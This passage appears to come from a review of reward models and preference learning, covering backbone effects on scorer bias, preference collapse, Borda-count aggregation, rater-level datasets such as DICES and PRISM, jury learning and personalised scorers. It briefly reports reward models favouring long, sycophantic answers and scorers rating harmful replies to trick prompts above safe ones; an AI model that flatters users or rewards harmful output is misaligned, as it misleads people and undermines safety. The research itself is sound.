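The raw formula gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the team multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability in the two models. "Freedom" then had the highest value and, apart from a formatting symbol, "Love" had the lowest. "Freedom" ranked above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes.

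The strongest evidence comes from reward models the team trained itself, starting from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model and using the same preference data and training settings for both. With Skywork's 77,000 pairs, the gap between them narrowed at first, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. When the team varied the amount of data from Unified Feedback, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove the gap.

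Even that may not be enough for other backbones or training methods. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. A large gap also remained between another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models after more than 630,000 pairs, though the developer's method was designed to preserve some of the backbone's abilities. The one-word replies show that the backbone matters, but not how much it affects the scores of full answers.

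This makes it harder to attribute a scorer's leanings to its raters. HPSv2 and PickScore share a backbone but treat race very differently, so preference data and training matter. But the Llama and Gemma experiment shows that the backbone can also matter when the data are identical. It may matter most for small, carefully collected datasets such as HelpSteer2, which has only 10,681 pairs, about a tenth of the number it took to bring the Llama and Gemma models close together.

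### Effects on the trained chatbot

Christian and colleagues suggest that chatbots will inherit these differences, but neither they, Elle, nor Mire and colleagues trained any chatbots. A chatbot can differ from its reward model because training starts from the chatbot's own pretrained model and usually stops well short of the highest possible score.

Bai and colleagues measured bias in chatbots trained on human feedback. The chatbots expressed more positive sentiment towards all racial and religious groups than the original language models did, but their gender biases closely followed those of the original models. That suggests the starting model can matter more than the reward for some biases, although Bai and colleagues could not tell whether this was specific to their dataset.

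The reward clearly affects other biases. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes editing a reward model to reduce its preference for long answers and for sycophancy, meaning telling users what they want to hear. The researchers then trained two small language models with the original and edited versions. The models trained with the edited version were less wordy and less sycophantic, and their answers were just as good. Using the edited version to pick the best of several answers had the same benefits.

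No one seems to have run an equivalent experiment for opinions or dialect. One could train copies of the same chatbot with four reward models, one for each pairing of two rater groups with two backbones, then test the chatbots on ordinary requests written in both AAE and mainstream English. If the same differences between rater groups appeared with both backbones, they would be much better evidence of the raters' influence than any audit of a downloaded reward model.

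## Scorers that record disagreement between raters

Suppose 60% of raters prefer picture A to picture B and 40% prefer B. A Bradley-Terry scorer that learns this perfectly scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the original generator drew the two equally often, then under the tilting formula with b = 0.1 the trained generator draws A about 98% of the time, and the raters who prefer B almost never see it.

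Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call extreme cases of this "preference collapse". They replace the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, so that training maximises the average of r(x) − log p(x). The optimum is p(x) ∝ exp(r(x)), at which the trained model produces A 60% of the time whatever the original model did. The method worked only partly on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, where it reduced divergence from the scorer's implied shares from 2.23 to 1.57 (zero would be a perfect match).

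A generator can match the raters' shares and still often give people the picture they like less. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, a generator that draws A 60% of the time at random gives a user the preferred picture 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always draws A does so 60% of the time. Variety helps people who see several pictures and pick one. To do better with a single picture, the generator needs information about the user.

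### How pooled choices become a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a scorer trained on the choices of people who disagree, with no record of who made each choice, ranks the options by Borda count if raters compare every pair equally often. Borda count is a voting rule based on each option's average share of wins against the others.

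Suppose 60% of raters rank three pictures in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Picture | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both others, but B scores highest because everyone prefers it to C. With b = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the generator would draw B about 95% of the time, although most people prefer A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failing of Borda counts.

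B is at least a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. C's influence is harder to defend, because A would win if C weren't in the dataset. Whoever chooses the pictures can therefore change the winner without changing anyone's opinion. The 60% could also make A win by pretending to prefer C to B, which is why Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport.

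Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US, so the scorer gives lower scores to answers that mention them. The poorer students lose far more than the others gain. Ratings could record how strong each preference is, but the researchers warn that favouring people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

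Disagreement is common in the data behind language reward models. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used individual judgments to show that annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In the disagreements they checked by hand, annotators differed most often about how long an answer should be. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% of these cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

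Reward models' scores barely reflect these disagreements. One of Skywork's models gave the answer it scored higher an 84% chance of winning on average when the annotators agreed, and 76% when most of them had called the pair a tie.

### Datasets that keep track of who answered

Subtracting attractiveness from a score, or training a scorer with the opposite bias, works only if the developer already knows what the bias is. A dataset that records who gave each answer lets developers look for differences they didn't expect.

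For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the US judged the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each rater answered 16 questions about safety and gave their gender, race and age group. The team removed 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 judgments of every conversation. That is enough for researchers to repeatedly draw small panels and see how often the verdict depends on who is chosen, which they can't do with the usual three to five raters.

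For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. The participants chose their own topics and rated the replies without guidelines, and the dataset links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. But the participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

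Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to simulate groups of 100 people choosing one model for everybody. When only men chose, people who were not men tended to be worse off. When only white people chose, the average result for the US sample improved but non-white people did worse, so an overall average would have hidden the harm. No model suited everyone, and even the most popular one in the US sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they saw replies from up to four models.

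### Letting the developer choose a jury

Jury learning uses records of this kind to predict how each individual rater would judge something new. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, tested it on social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. It works in four steps:

1. A model learns an embedding for each comment, each rater and each demographic group, and combines them to predict each rater's score.
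2. The developer fills 12 seats by describing the jurors, for example six women and six men, half of them Black.
3. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description and averages the predicted scores within each.
4. The median of those averages becomes the verdict.

The predictions missed individual raters' scores by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that gives one answer for everybody. The improvement was largest for Black raters, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

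Gordon and colleagues then asked online moderators to design juries. In the 16 juries the researchers could analyse, the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times the share of non-white raters in the original data. Using these juries changed about 14% of the classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that raters had disagreed about. The study did not check whether the communities preferred the new decisions.

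Jury learning could supply a reward, but it would not by itself prevent uniform output. The jury's verdict is still one number, so a generator trained to maximise it would move towards whatever that jury liked best on average.

### Scorers for one person

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, fitted a separate scorer to each of 631 Pick-a-Pic users. They first trained a shared model to rate pictures on 50 visual dimensions, which they had condensed from about 500 attributes such as art style, colour and mood. A user's score for a picture is a weighted sum of those 50 ratings:

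r_u = (G + d_u) · s

where s is the list of ratings, G the weights shared by everyone and d_u the user's own departures from them. Training chooses the weights that best explain the users' past choices and penalises large departures, so someone with little history gets a scorer close to the shared one.

Personal weights predicted 77% of the choices the team held back for testing, compared with 69.5% for shared weights. Some of the gain may come from repeated pictures. Pick-a-Pic reused each winner in the next comparison, so if the team split the comparisons at random, the same picture could appear in both training and testing. Splitting them by prompt would give a stricter test.

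The team also used the personal scorers to optimise the starting noise of Stable Diffusion 3.5. GPT-5.5, working from a profile of each user, preferred the results to the generator's ordinary pictures in 63% of comparisons. The users themselves did not judge these comparisons. Average PickScore and HPS scores hardly changed, so if the users would prefer the new pictures, a developer who relied on those shared scorers would miss the improvement.

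An earlier experiment, reported in *Correct for Whom?* (Goree, Khoo and Crandall, 2023), was less encouraging. It adapted an older model to 165 people using 20 comparisons from each. The model's average accuracy in predicting their other choices stayed at about 43%, but the spread in accuracy between people doubled, so personalisation helped some people and hurt others. The two studies used different models and questions, so the newer method may be better, but a developer should still check the results for each user.

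### Predicting the spread of opinions

A scorer can also predict how opinions will vary without identifying individual raters. AVA made this possible in 2012 by publishing the distribution of votes for each photograph. Goree and colleagues cite papers from 2017 and 2018 whose models predict such distributions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues do something similar with comparisons. One version of their scorer gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts

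P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A leads by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If both are 2, it wins 64% of the time.

They tested the idea on HH-RLHF without giving the scorer labels for which choices were about helpfulness and which were about harmlessness. The scorer still detected the hidden conflict between the two. The share of variation in scores attributable to the text was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the combined data.

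The team then gave the scorers pairs of safe and harmful replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot. An ordinary scorer rated the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. A second version of the new scorer did so 32% of the time using its average prediction, but only 13% of the time using the bottom 1% of its predicted range. This version's accuracy on helpfulness was only two points below the ordinary scorer's.

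Scoring a reply by the bottom of the range in effect gives a veto to whoever would like it least. That makes sense for dangerous instructions, but for pictures it would penalise any style that some people dislike, and could worsen HPSv3's problem with unconventional pictures.

### How much demographics predict

Choosing jurors by race or age assumes that these characteristics say something about a person's judgments. For individuals they say little:

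- Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, found that no single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in ratings of the same text. In DICES the maximum was 1.7%.
- *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) examined ten text datasets and found that raters' recorded characteristics together explained between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variation.
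- For photographs, Goree and colleagues could explain only 2.3% of people's disagreements with the average ratings, even after adding the pictures' style and content to demographics.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) gave a toxicity model information about raters' groups and found no significant improvement in predicting individuals' ratings. In Gordon and colleagues' experiment, group information reduced the average error from 0.90 to 0.81, and identifying the individual rater reduced it to 0.61.

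More detailed profiles can do better. In *iNews* (2025), a study of emotional reactions to news, the news alone explained 13.1% of the variation in how strongly people reacted, and adding their characteristics raised this to 28.6%.

The effect of a rater's characteristics can also depend on the text. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) found no reliable effect of any characteristic on its own in the two datasets it analysed in full, but in one of them, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. A fixed jury may therefore suit some topics better than others.

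Wang and colleagues reply that demographics matter more for groups than for individuals, because personal quirks average out over many people while shared differences remain. Adding demographics hardly changed their models' accuracy for individual raters, but reduced the squared error for the whole population's average from 0.191 to about 0.13. Any information that makes the answers vary might produce part of that gain. A model that answers yes or no without knowing the rater may give nearly the same answer every time, so its average will be close to 0 or 1. Giving the models shuffled profiles would test this explanation.

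The reply is sound in principle, and it matters more for rewards than for classification, because demographics can be nearly useless for predicting one person's choice and still strongly affect what a generator produces. Suppose 57% of one group prefer A, and 43% of another equally large group do. Group membership then explains only 2% of the variation in choices. But with b = 0.1 and equal starting odds, a generator trained on the first group's choices would produce A 94% of the time, and one trained on the second group's would produce it 6% of the time.

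### Who chooses, and who benefits

Someone still has to choose the jury, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could exclude a relevant group or pick racist jurors. A company could also blame the jury for its own decisions. They respond that every classifier already has an implicit jury, which was 74% white in their data, and that developers should publish the jury's composition so that outsiders can challenge it. This is a convincing case for disclosure, but it leaves open who should have the final decision.

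Personal scorers avoid that problem but need a history of each user's choices. Every user in Bai and colleagues' study had supplied at least 61 choices, more than many casual users would. Such scorers can also simply give people more of what they already like. Bai and colleagues warn that personalisation may reinforce biased preferences and that the learned weights may reveal sensitive information. A user who always picks white faces could get a generator that draws almost only white faces. A developer could reduce this risk by personalising colour and style but not who appears in a picture.

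Some judgments shouldn't depend on taste. In 30% of all DICES conversations, an expert called the conversation unsafe while the crowd's majority called it safe. The reverse happened in only 4%. The experts also write the rating guidelines, so their verdicts aren't a neutral standard. Still, a developer that relied on the crowd would have approved many replies that its own policy forbids. The obvious solution is to apply fixed rules to serious harms and personal or group preferences to everything else, though people will disagree about which harms count as serious.

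Including more people can also mean taking more from them. Participants in PRISM earned £9 an hour, and Kirk and colleagues call such participation "thin" because the people who provide feedback rarely share in the profits. Members of targeted groups who serve on a jury about harassment have to read abuse and disclose private facts about themselves, and the developer can keep using their predicted opinions long after they have left. Leaving these groups out doesn't protect them, since the scorer will still rate text and pictures about them. Consent, privacy protections and better pay would help, but they wouldn't give participants a say in how a company uses their answers.

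### From experiments to everyday training

All the results above come from research experiments. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues described majority voting as the standard way to combine annotators' answers for a reward model. Two years later, Bai and colleagues said their method was the first to build an image user's profile directly from past choices. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a commercial developer already trains a widely used model this way.

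Data for training scorers that record disagreement is now available. Pick-a-Pic records which user made each choice, and Zhang and colleagues released the individual judgments behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. Their scorer, which predicts a range of opinions, was clearly better than standard ones at identifying pairs of responses that raters disagreed on.
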